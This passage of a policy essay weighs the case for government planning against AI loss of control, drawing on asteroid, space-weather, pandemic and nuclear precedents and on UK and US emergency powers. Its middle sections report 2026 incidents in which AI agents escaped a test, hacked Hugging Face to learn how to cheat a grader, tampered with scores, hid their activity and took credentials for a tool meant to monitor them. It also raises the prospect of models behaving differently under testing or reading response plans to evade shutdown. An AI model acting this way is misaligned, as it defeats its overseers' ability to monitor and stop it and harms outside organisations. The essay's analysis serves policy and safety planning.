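According to RAL Space (2013), discussions on including space weather in the national assessment began in May 2010, and scientists formed an expert group that November to advise officials independently. The government added the risk to its confidential assessment in 2011 and published it in the register in January 2012. SpaceRef's *UK Government Space Weather Preparedness Strategy* (2015) records that responsibility later moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department. Mike Hapgood said that people sometimes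 took the scenario for science fiction, according to Civil Service World's *Sunshine friend or foe*. The Institute for Security and Technology reports the same reaction to AI loss of control.

By 2025 the British government put the chance of a severe space weather event within five years at 5–25%, according to the National Audit Office. Forecasters can warn of a geomagnetic storm, which can threaten electricity grids, 18 hours to four days ahead. But they can estimate its strength accurately only about half an hour before it arrives (National Audit Office, *The UK's resilience to severe space weather*, 2026). Grid operators therefore have to decide in advance what to do at each level of severity.

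#### The American strategy and exercise

The US government formed a task force on space weather in November 2014 and published a national strategy and action plan in October 2015. In 2019 the Department of Homeland Security added an operating concept for an approaching storm, to guide agencies in writing their own plans. AI loss of control has no hazard-specific document of this kind. In October 2020 Congress passed the PROSWIFT Act, which defined each agency's role and established the task force's successor in law.

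The first exercise to cover a storm from solar eruption to recovery took place on 8–9 May 2024, more than eight years after the strategy had called for exercises. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Space Weather Tabletop Exercise After-Action Report* (2025) describes how participants from more than 35 departments and agencies, in Maryland and Colorado, responded to an imagined series of eruptions in 2028.

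At one point in the exercise, civilian and military forecasters agreed that a solar flare had disrupted radio communications, while another agency reported a possible cyberattack. Responders to an AI incident could be similarly unsure of the cause, and they would have no equivalent of a solar observatory to identify it. Participants found that official notices needed to explain what a storm might do to infrastructure, because its scientific rating meant little to many of the people who had to act.

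The strongest geomagnetic storm in more than 20 years began during the exercise. Forecasters issued their first severe storm watch in almost two decades, and key participants had to divide their time between the real storm and the simulated one. The real storm moved many satellites out of position, which made Earth orbit unsafe for days, according to Live Science's *The US isn't prepared for a big solar storm, exercise finds*.

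The exercise's organisers deliberately left out industry and foreign governments, so the companies that run much of the electricity grid could not test their part of the plan. The real storm did not test the response to an extreme case like the Carrington event.

### Conditions that helped

These two histories suggest several conditions that make it easier to plan for a catastrophe before it happens:

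| Condition | Asteroids | Space weather | AI loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable hazard | Astronomers calculate the date and chance of an impact | Forecasters observe eruptions and estimate arrival times | Researchers test relevant abilities but cannot calculate the chance of an escape |
| An agreed scale | Torino scale | Separate scales for radio blackouts, radiation and geomagnetic storms | Competing proposals |
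| A responsible agency | NASA's planetary defense office | Forecasting centres and lead departments | No public lead for the response |
| A cheap first step | Searching with telescopes | Monitoring the Sun | Reporting and monitoring, partly in place |
| Small precedents | Chelyabinsk | The storms of 1989 and 2024 | Breaches by AI agents in 2026 |

Searching for asteroids was a good first step because it was useful even without an emergency and was a smaller commitment than building a fleet of spacecraft to stop one. Astronomers have found about 95% of near-Earth objects over a kilometre wide, and none currently threatens Earth, so the search reduced the estimated danger before anyone could deflect an asteroid.

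Two successful cases can't show which conditions are necessary. Quebec had provided a serious precedent and scientists could already measure solar storms, but Britain still took 21 years to start planning. A fairer test would also include hazards that met the conditions and never received a plan. The British register includes a foreign nuclear miscalculation, which suggests that a calculated frequency, at least, is not essential.

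### Comparing asteroids and storms with AI

AI loss of control most clearly meets the condition of having small precedents. The attack on Hugging Face and the breach of the Medicare portal harmed real organisations without causing a catastrophe. They may draw attention to existing proposals for AI planning, as Chelyabinsk did for asteroid planning. The British announcement of October 2026, which followed both incidents, fits that pattern.

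Physicists can estimate how much damage an asteroid would do from its size and speed, so the Chelyabinsk explosion helps them predict the effects of bigger impacts. The AI incidents are a less clear guide to a larger one, because no comparable calculation connects an agent that breaks into a website with a system that nobody can shut down. The larger event might require abilities that the smaller ones did not involve.

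Governments could supply two of the missing conditions without waiting for new science, by agreeing on a scale and choosing a lead agency. The asteroid thresholds would be a useful template because each is tied to an action, unlike the warning levels proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology. In an AI version, governments could start by issuing a notice that requests only that cloud companies look for copies of a model, and require stronger evidence before anyone disconnects a data centre.

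The danger from AI is much harder to measure than the danger from an asteroid. For the asteroid 2024 YR4, three centres used separate methods and reached similar peak estimates of the chance of impact, at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. Experts on AI disagree about whether loss of control is even possible. More observations of an asteroid usually settle for decades whether it is a threat, but a safety test of one AI model may reveal little about the next. Developers also keep adding new models, while NASA can work through a catalogue of objects whose number hardly changes.

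Unlike an asteroid or a storm, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, so a reassuring result could be misleading. A model that could read a response plan might avoid the behaviour that would trigger the plan. Planners could keep some details secret, but they would lose part of the openness that helped with the asteroid 2024 YR4. More than 60 observatories and other facilities contributed observations, and an amateur astronomer in Japan helped confirm the asteroid within hours.

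Companies hold most of the evidence about AI incidents and may have commercial or legal reasons not to share it. Astronomers, by contrast, send their asteroid measurements to a single clearing house, the Minor Planet Center, and other specialists can check the calculations. A similar body for AI could compare developers' records with victims' records. Countries also have little reason to compete over asteroids, while the United States and China both want to lead in AI.

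In one respect, AI is easier to influence than solar eruptions, which people can't stop. People decide which AI systems to build and how much access to give them.

### Nuclear and pandemic planning

Pandemics are a closer comparison than asteroids for planning the response to AI loss of control. A pathogen replicates, crosses borders and is easiest to contain early. It can also change in ways that defeat countermeasures. In its scenario for an unknown pathogen, the UK government assumes a rate of illness and acknowledges that the real rate could be higher or lower. Officials could make similar assumptions about how fast an AI system would spread, as long as they used several scenarios instead of relying on one, as pandemic planners did with influenza before Covid-19.

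The comparison is weaker on likelihood, because past pandemics give planners some idea of how often to expect one. It is also weaker on motive, because a virus can evolve to evade a vaccine but can't deliberately obstruct the laboratory staff who are studying it by locking them out or reading their messages.

Nuclear planning is a closer model for prevention. People build both nuclear technology and AI, relatively few organisations can produce the most dangerous versions, and governments can inspect those organisations before an accident. Nuclear planners also have to consider deliberate attacks, accidents and misunderstandings between countries. But an AI system might copy itself to other computers, which a reactor or warhead cannot do. Officials could therefore borrow inspections and access controls from nuclear safety, and use pandemic planning as the model for tracing and containing a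 system that had already spread.

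## What is the case for waiting until such an event has been observed?

The strongest reason to wait is that nobody can calculate how likely AI loss of control is, so any plan would rest partly on guesswork. Like most arguments for waiting, this is a stronger objection to expensive or restrictive plans than to a short plan that would also help in other emergencies. The incidents of 2026 have also made it debatable whether the first case has already happened.

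### No base rate

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published on their website AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of this risk rest only on personal judgement. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth by combining a physical model with data on thousands of small impacts. There are no comparable records for AI, and no such model.

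Those judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade each other. A quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the specialist forecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that these two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100.

Someone who exaggerates every rare danger can look just as accurate as someone who doesn't, so past accuracy can't show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports that probability, but the other never reports a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better, a judge would need about 100 million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

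*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show this. It gives the asteroid 2024 YR4 as another example.

But the warning procedure for that asteroid was useful and cost little, so a risk that may be zero can still deserve a plan. Without a calculated probability, people planning for a loss of control of AI would have to act on events, such as a developer confirming that its model was running on someone else's computers. They could recognise such an event without knowing how often to expect it.

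The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, doubts that speculative risks are a separate category. According to its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider speculative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were 16% or lower, and a quarter were 40% or higher.

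The AI Futures Project also compares the argument with early doubts about Covid-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described "base-raters", who thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. The project argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger sometimes act as if they were certain of safety. Covid-19 is a convenient example because the feared event happened, though the project also mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which came to nothing. The comparison shows only that a lack of proof is a poor reason to do nothing.

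### A break-even sum

Officials could try to avoid estimating the probability by asking how high it would have to be to justify a plan. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plan costs £10 million and would avert £10 billion in losses if it were needed. The plan would pay for itself if the chance of needing it over its lifetime were more than 0.1%, since 0.1% of £10 billion is £10 million. Officials wouldn't need to know whether the chance was 1% or 10%.

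Narayanan and Kapoor reject both inputs to sums like this. An official who claims that the chance is above 0.1% is still guessing. The consequences are also uncertain, and a policy might even do more harm than good. Two changes to the example show how much this matters:

| Assumption | Expected cost of the plan | Loss averted if needed | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original figures | £10 million | £10 billion | 0.1% |
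| The plan averts only a tenth as much | £10 million | £1 billion | 1% |
| It also brings a 1% chance of a mistaken shutdown costing £5 billion | £60 million | £1 billion | 6% |

The break-even chance has risen sixtyfold, and nobody has good evidence for any of the three rows. The calculation becomes even less useful if someone assigns an almost infinite value to preventing extinction, because then any cost seems justified.

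Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, through policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. In their 2025 essay, they favour resilience to many kinds of shocks and describe several measures as "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government.

Much of a response plan, such as a list of emergency contacts at cloud companies, would pass this test without any estimate of how likely loss of control is. A permanent power to close data centres would be harder to justify, because Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Their approach therefore helps governments decide which parts of a plan to write first.

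Resilience can also conflict with containment. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support releasing models openly, partly so that defenders can use them, and accept that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Responders can ask a developer to switch off a model running on the developer's own computers, but the developer can't switch off copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

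### Planners' time

Emergency planners have limited time, and criminals already use AI to do harm. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, argues that a focus on existential risk distracts from damage people can observe today. Narayanan and Kapoor think if AI develops like earlier technologies, problems such as job losses, discrimination and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophic misalignment. An official who agreed and had one planner to spare would have good reason to assign that person to something other than loss of control.

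Planning for loss of control takes staff time away from existing threats, but how much depends on the size of the plan. If a government with 40 emergency planners asked three of them to spend six months on a short annex about loss of control, they would use 18 of the year's 480 person-months, or just under 4%. Some of their work, such as finding out who at a cloud company can suspend an account at night, would also help colleagues who plan for misuse. This argument for waiting is much stronger against a permanent team of engineers trained to trace copies of a model, because those engineers could otherwise spend all their time on attacks that are already happening.

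### Planning for the wrong system

A plan written now might describe systems that no longer exist when officials need it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter *AI #195* of 19 November 2026, listed new models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had succeeded the companies' leading models of September. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, takes them to mean that safety laws passed now would "aim for the wrong targets".

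Later changes to the 2025 essay's position support the warning. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from September 2026, accepts that the essay paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, was too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. A planner who relied on the essay might have prepared for failures at hospitals and banks that used AI, but the attack on Hugging Face came from a developer's own tests.

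The same mistakes count against waiting, because they made the danger seem further away than it was. In his slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan judged that preparations for catastrophic risks were "on track". In a Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he called the worries about AI valid but expected its large effects to take decades. If people can't predict AI well enough to write a plan, they also can't know that they have time to wait.

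A short annex would go out of date more slowly than a detailed plan, because most of its tasks are the same whichever model has escaped. Planners could also base it on several scenarios rather than a single guess, which British pandemic planning relied on before Covid-19.

### Waiting for a smaller warning

Waiting would be fairly safe if small failures always came well before large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot stole them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a machine with an important decision. They think the incidents of 2026 fit this pattern, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

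Not every company is so careful. In a 2026 Deloitte survey cited by Jackson, only one in five companies already using AI reported mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents. The AI Futures Project points out that danger can also grow very quickly, even without a sudden jump. A small incident is a useful warning only if governments have time to prepare before a large one, and CNAS considers a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks because effective safeguards take time to develop. After the attack on Hugging Face, the British government took three months just to announce work on a response.

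Small incidents may also become harder to detect as systems improve. According to *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, OpenAI first noticed its agents' unauthorised activity when they crashed a server. More skilful agents might not have crashed it. Officials could see fewer warnings as systems became more dangerous if those systems also became better at concealment.

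Officials can also find weaknesses without waiting for an incident. In April and June 2025, more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises about a loss of control at a leading AI company. The exercises showed that monitoring and response were well behind what AI systems could do, according to the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

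Narayanan and Kapoor do not recommend waiting either. In their September essay, they call for urgent investment in AI control, meaning safeguards outside a model that limit what it can do. They believe known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem.

### Pressure on developers

A response plan could make an incident more likely if developers took more risks because they expected the government to deal with the consequences. Economists call this moral hazard. Politicians might also feel less need to regulate AI companies once they could cite a plan.

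A plan that halved the damage from an incident would still do more harm than good if it made developers so careless that the chance of an incident more than doubled. A plan that reduced the damage by only 10% would do more harm than good if the chance rose by more than about 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). Moral hazard is therefore a greater concern with a weak plan that reassures people than with an effective one.

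One remedy is to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. Narayanan and Kapoor support this and want policymakers to make the liability clear. A company that had to pay for disconnected services and repairs would gain little from the government's preparations. Liability works less well for the worst cases, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

Experts have doubts about many of the ways to put pressure on developers. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a RAND study from January and February 2025. Over three rounds, 24 US experts on AI technology and policy judged 11 categories of measures intended to make catastrophic harm less likely. The experts were not very optimistic about most categories, and by the end they had become more sceptical that most were feasible.

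The experts rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to discover and disclose risks as the most promising measures. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

Romanosky and colleagues asked about prevention, so their results do not assess response plans. If the experts were right, strict rules were unlikely anyway, so a response plan would have little regulation to displace. But a reassuring plan could weaken the public pressure that voluntary measures depend on. The panel was also small and answered more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed some experts' minds about what is feasible.

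### A plan the system could read

An AI system might read a published plan and use it to avoid being stopped. Developers train models on public documents, and many agents can search the internet. Some evidence suggests that agents look for this kind of information. According to The New Indian Express, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how an automated grader worked so they could cheat it more convincingly. Agents later obtained the login details for a security tool meant to monitor them.

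A government can keep parts of its plan secret if it worries that an AI system might read them. It could publish who is in charge, which powers they have and what hospitals should do, but withhold the signs that investigators look for and the order in which responders would disconnect computers. Some measures would work even if the system knew about them. A model can't keep running on a server without power, although knowing that responders might cut the power could give it a reason to copy itself elsewhere sooner.

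Officials without a plan would have to write one during the emergency, possibly using email that the AI system could read. A plan written earlier and kept on paper would be less exposed.

### Has loss of control already been observed?

By 9 September 2026, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* had counted three major incidents in which AI agents escaped the isolated environments meant to contain them. People who accept that these incidents happened still disagree about whether they involved a loss of control in the sense that matters for emergency planning.

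The Institute for Security and Technology lists the breach of Hugging Face as the first documented case in its account of how its warnings are coming true. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. AI agents carried out the attack without any person ordering it. They divided the work among themselves, and some tried to interfere with their scores or conceal what they were doing.

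The effects also spread well beyond the test. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, reports that the activity involved accounts at four outside services, one used as a relay and another as storage. The New Indian Express reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure and that OpenAI needed about two months to get a full picture of what had happened.

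Critics think these facts mainly show that OpenAI was careless. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented the breach. She thinks talk of autonomous models helps OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products seem powerful. Recorded Future, which sells security services, also blames poor governance in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*.

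The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with safeguards switched off, and some of their tasks were practically impossible. OpenAI could shut down the computers the agents ran on, and Hugging Face had already stopped the attack without OpenAI's help. The incident therefore doesn't show that an AI system could survive a determined effort to stop it.

OpenAI still lost control of its agents, even though carelessness explains why. If a model escaped onto a hospital's computers, responders would need the same powers and skills whether or not the company had been careless. The cause matters more for judging how often to expect such incidents. If Khlaaf is right, better engineering could make them rare. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the breach as one of Perrow's normal accidents. On that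 view, careful companies would have such accidents too, and governments would have more reason to prepare.

Containing the attack on Hugging Face was probably not costly enough for the attack to meet the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and it looks like a deviation on the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues. Governments have therefore seen small losses of control but not yet the kind that would need a national emergency response.

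Officials who prefer to wait until a loss of control has been observed should decide now what would count as one. For example, they could count a model that is still running on other people's computers a day after its developer and the computers' owners tried to stop it. Without such a test, officials could put off planning after every incident by blaming the developer's mistakes, since investigators will nearly always find some.

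## Could planning for loss of control lead to abuse of emergency powers?

Planning for AI loss of control could lead to abuse if it gave ministers a broad new power to shut down computers on their own judgement. But without a plan, leaders would probably turn to the broad emergency powers governments already have, which legislators mostly wrote for wars, natural disasters and foreign enemies. A narrow power with limits set in advance would be easier to control than those. In September 2026 the British government rejected a proposal for a last-resort shutdown power.

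### How an issue becomes an emergency

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how governments come to take measures outside normal politics, a process they call securitization. Someone with authority, usually a political leader or senior official, declares that there is a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as a state. An audience, which might be parliament, the public or a small group of officials, then has to accept the claim. If it does, the leader or official can break rules that would otherwise apply, for example by keeping decisions secret or acting without the usual vote.

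The declaration is only a "securitizing move" until the audience accepts it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to handle issues through ordinary politics, where opponents can challenge them, but accepted that emergency measures are sometimes unavoidable. Their theory is about how people justify such measures, so it can't be used to determine whether a threat is real. Leaders can abuse their powers in a real emergency as well as an invented one.

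By this account, AI was only partly securitized in 2026. AI researchers made the most alarming declarations. On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). That week Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", which are serious but well short of extinction.

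Much of the public seems ready to accept the stronger claim. In a poll cited by the Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it moderately or significantly likely. But exceptional measures had not followed. The British government promised that any new measures would be proportionate, and Jay Clayton, who heads the American Super Intelligence Force, preferred to rely on existing law. A serious incident could change this quickly, because many people already believe in the threat.

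Governments can also securitize AI, or present it as a security matter, to speed up its development. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng argued that China's central government securitized AI to mobilise local governments, companies, academics and the public behind it. He warned that this could undermine China's own aims for the technology. A government that saw AI as essential to national survival might abuse emergency powers to keep data centres running over local objections, rather than to shut them down.

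### Powers that governments already have

#### The Civil Contingencies Act

In Britain, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows the government to make temporary laws called emergency regulations. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in all or part of the UK, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries and disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy. The Act doesn't require a person to have caused the emergency, so the runaway payments system described earlier would qualify if it stopped enough wages and card payments.

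Ministers must meet three conditions to use emergency regulations. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it, because existing law might be too slow or not effective enough. The need must also be urgent. The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them if involving him would cause serious delay.

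Emergency regulations can override other Acts and allow officials to requisition or destroy property, with or without compensation. Ministers could therefore probably order a British data centre to disconnect a customer or shut down, although no government has tried. They could not expect a data centre abroad to obey such an order. They would have a weaker case for acting against a model that had copied itself to British servers but harmed nobody, because they would have to argue that serious damage was about to occur.

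The Act has strong safeguards. Regulations must be proportionate and compatible with human rights law, and they can't ban strikes or introduce conscription. They lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and even with approval they lapse 30 days after they were made. Ministers can then make new regulations, which also need Parliament's approval.

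#### American laws

The United States has several laws that a president or governor might try to use:

| Law | When it applies | Could it shut down a model or data centre? |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The president declares an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad | Only if a foreign country or person has an interest in the property or transaction |
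| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president needs goods, services or facilities for national defence, including the protection of critical infrastructure | Not directly, but the president might claim the computing capacity for other work |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act (1934) | Various national emergencies for radio, but only war or the threat of war for wired networks | Perhaps the network connections, in war or under threat of war |
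| State disaster laws | The governor declares a disaster | Probably in many states, but only within the state |

None of the three federal laws fits the earlier example of a maintenance system that escapes from data centres in Virginia. The threat is domestic, there is no war, and the government wants to stop a computer rather than obtain its services. A president could still argue that one of the laws applies. If a few copies had reached Germany, lawyers might describe the threat as substantially foreign. The courts might reject that argument, but perhaps only after the emergency was over.

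A governor might have an easier time because many state laws, as the Cato Institute points out, define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many also allow a governor who has declared a disaster to suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. These powers might be enough to close a data centre, but they would also allow many measures with little connection to AI. An AI Kill Switch Act before Congress was at a very early stage in September, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

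### The British dispute over a shutdown power

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create a power designed for AI emergencies. Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment, including Conservatives and Iqbal Mohamed, who had asked ministers in February about loss of control and the risk register. The full text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

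Sobel's clause would have allowed regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Within seven days of the order, the minister would have had to report to Parliament and try to arrange a debate.

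The clause would also require data centres to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure channel open to ministers and hold regular exercises. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. These duties would fill several gaps in general emergency plans.

Some of the wording was broad enough to invite abuse. The power would apply even if a person controlled the AI system, so it would extend to many serious cyber attacks. The compromise would only need a reasonable likelihood of contributing to large-scale disruption, and no independent body would have to confirm the facts. Operators could ask the High Court to cancel enforcement measures, such as the closure of their premises, and to order compensation. But the clause set no expiry date for a shutdown order and did not require Parliament to vote on it.

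In another respect, the clause was too narrow for loss of control. It covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A model that escaped from a developer's internal tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July, might not have been covered.

In early September, after the Commons had finished with the bill on 16 June, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a last-resort shutdown power in the House of Lords. TechRadar reports that he called it a "vital safety net" and a democratically accountable way to stop a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. He also argued that the government lacked a "clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". The Civil Contingencies Act probably allows ministers to order a shutdown in a severe emergency, but only through regulations they would have to write at the time,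 so his complaint about clarity was fair.

The Cabinet Office rejected the proposal on 11 September. LBC quotes a spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government also said that companies were responsible for making their products safe.

This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to stop AI worldwide, but Clement-Jones had asked for less. In the payments example, shutting down one British server could protect the bank transfers it was corrupting, even if other copies survived abroad. The reply also did not cover what ministers would do if a company had tried and failed to stop its own system.

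TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the data company ThoughtSpot, makes a more practical objection. Large organisations run thousands of models and connected services, so shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. The article argues that a shutdown power would not have prevented the incidents of 2026, and that companies should know what each agent can reach and be able to revoke its access. This is sensible advice for preventing an incident, but a government might need to order a company to revoke an agent's access, and a well-written power could include that as a first step.

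Not everyone in the industry opposed the idea. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells identity and access software, wanted the bill to consider kill switches, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

#### Where the bill stands

The government sought other powers in the same bill. Its amendments, listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would let a minister direct providers of essential services to remove, disable or modify a supplier's products if the products created a risk to national security and the minister considered the direction necessary and proportionate. A minister might use this power to make an electricity company disable an AI product, even though the government had refused a general power to shut AI systems down.

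These directions could be hard to scrutinise. If national security required it, a minister could withhold the reasons, skip consultation and forbid the company to reveal that the direction existed. A minister told MPs in February that Parliament would be able to examine even redacted directions, but a later letter described publication only as the "default position", according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, a legal commentary, finds that the proposals give more power to ministers than to those who scrutinise them.

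On 19 October the government added an amendment on AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how such incidents happen and stop them from recurring. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. She objects that Parliament would probably have only one real chance to examine the amendment, the following Monday.

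By late November the Lords had added AI agents to the bill, and MPs were debating it again. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the new clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller, who sells software for monitoring AI agents, wants stronger rules and Smith fears excessive ones, but both have reason to worry about a power whose scope a minister can't readily explain. By Miller's account, the clause helps the government investigate a loss of control but doesn't let it order a shutdown, a power the Commons business committee had listed as missing on 18 November.

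### The case for setting limits first

The Cato Institute argued in October 2026 that legislators should limit emergency powers over AI before anyone has a reason to use them. It accepted that a governor might need such powers in rare cases. But it warned that fear of AI could make officials comfortable with emergency powers before an emergency happens, and that state laws written for floods and enemy attacks would then allow almost anything.

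It proposes that an emergency declaration require verifiable findings, so that neither public anxiety nor a company's unchecked warning would be enough. For example, a technical body independent of the company could confirm that an AI system had disrupted the power grid. A governor's declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would need fresh evidence and another vote. Legislatures would also specify which powers applied to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

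The argument relies on what happened during Covid-19. The Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, but only in October 2020, about seven months after the governor first declared one. In 2021 Pennsylvania voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them, and legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere passed their own limits. The Cato Institute considers these reforms "reactive and unnecessarily partisan" because they came after governors had used the powers. By contrast, neither party knows in advance whose governor will be in office during an AI emergency.

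These cases show that courts, voters and legislators thought the old laws gave governors too much power. They don't show how often governors abuse emergency powers, since Cato chose states that changed their laws. The cases also concern how long an emergency lasts more than its first few hours, which matter most for stopping an AI system.

### Would improvised powers be worse?

Supporters of planning can reply that leaders will act in a catastrophe whether or not they have a plan, and that powers improvised in a crisis are more dangerous than powers a legislature has debated. American history offers some support. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No law clearly allowed it, but the Supreme Court didn't rule the seizure unlawful until 2 June, eight weeks later. In an AI emergency,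 a similar dispute could leave companies unsure whether to obey an order while the AI system was still spreading.

Britain's experience during Covid-19 is less encouraging for supporters of planning. The government did not need to improvise a power, but it chose an existing law with weaker checks. Ministers could have used the Civil Contingencies Act, which requires Parliament's approval within seven days. They instead imposed England's first national lockdown under a 1984 public health law that let them make urgent regulations without a prior vote. The regulations took effect on 26 March 2020, and MPs approved them 39 days later, on 4 May.

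Ministers could bypass a carefully limited emergency power to shut down AI systems if a looser law let them get the same result. Parliament could reduce this risk by requiring them to use the dedicated power for AI shutdowns, or by applying the same time limits to every law they might use. American legislators would have to consider both federal and state powers.

Planning also doesn't have to create any new power. The short annex discussed earlier could list the law that permits each step and the official who may use it. This would make abuse easier to spot, because judges and legislators could compare officials' actions with the powers listed in the plan. A new standing power is riskier, since a minister might be tempted to use it in an ordinary cyber attack. The case for creating one depends on whether the annex reveals a step responders need that no existing law allows.

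### Safeguards and their cost in speed

Most safeguards on emergency powers would not delay the first order:

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Objective trigger | An emergency declared because of public fear or political convenience | Small if responders already have the evidence, but days if they must first prove the cause |
| Independent findings | Reliance on a minister's or company's word | Hours to weeks, depending on access to records |
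| Short expiry | A temporary order that becomes permanent | None at first, but an order could end while copies remain |
| Legislative renewal | Long emergencies without public consent | None at first, but legislators must be able to meet |
| Judicial review | Unlawful or disproportionate orders | None if operators must obey first; possibly serious if a court suspends the order |
| Compensation | Careless or punitive shutdowns | None if payment comes later, though ministers may hesitate over the bill |

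The trigger and the independent findings are the most likely to cause a dangerous delay. OpenAI took nine days to link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and an outside body would probably have taken longer because it would have needed OpenAI's records. If a government had to wait for proof that an AI system was responsible, the system might spread before the government had the power to act.

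Legislators could require independent findings only for large measures, such as closing a whole data centre, and leave small ones to the pre-delegated authority described earlier. Cato's example of a disrupted power grid would be a suitable condition for large measures. If it were the condition for any action, responders would have to wait until people had already lost electricity.

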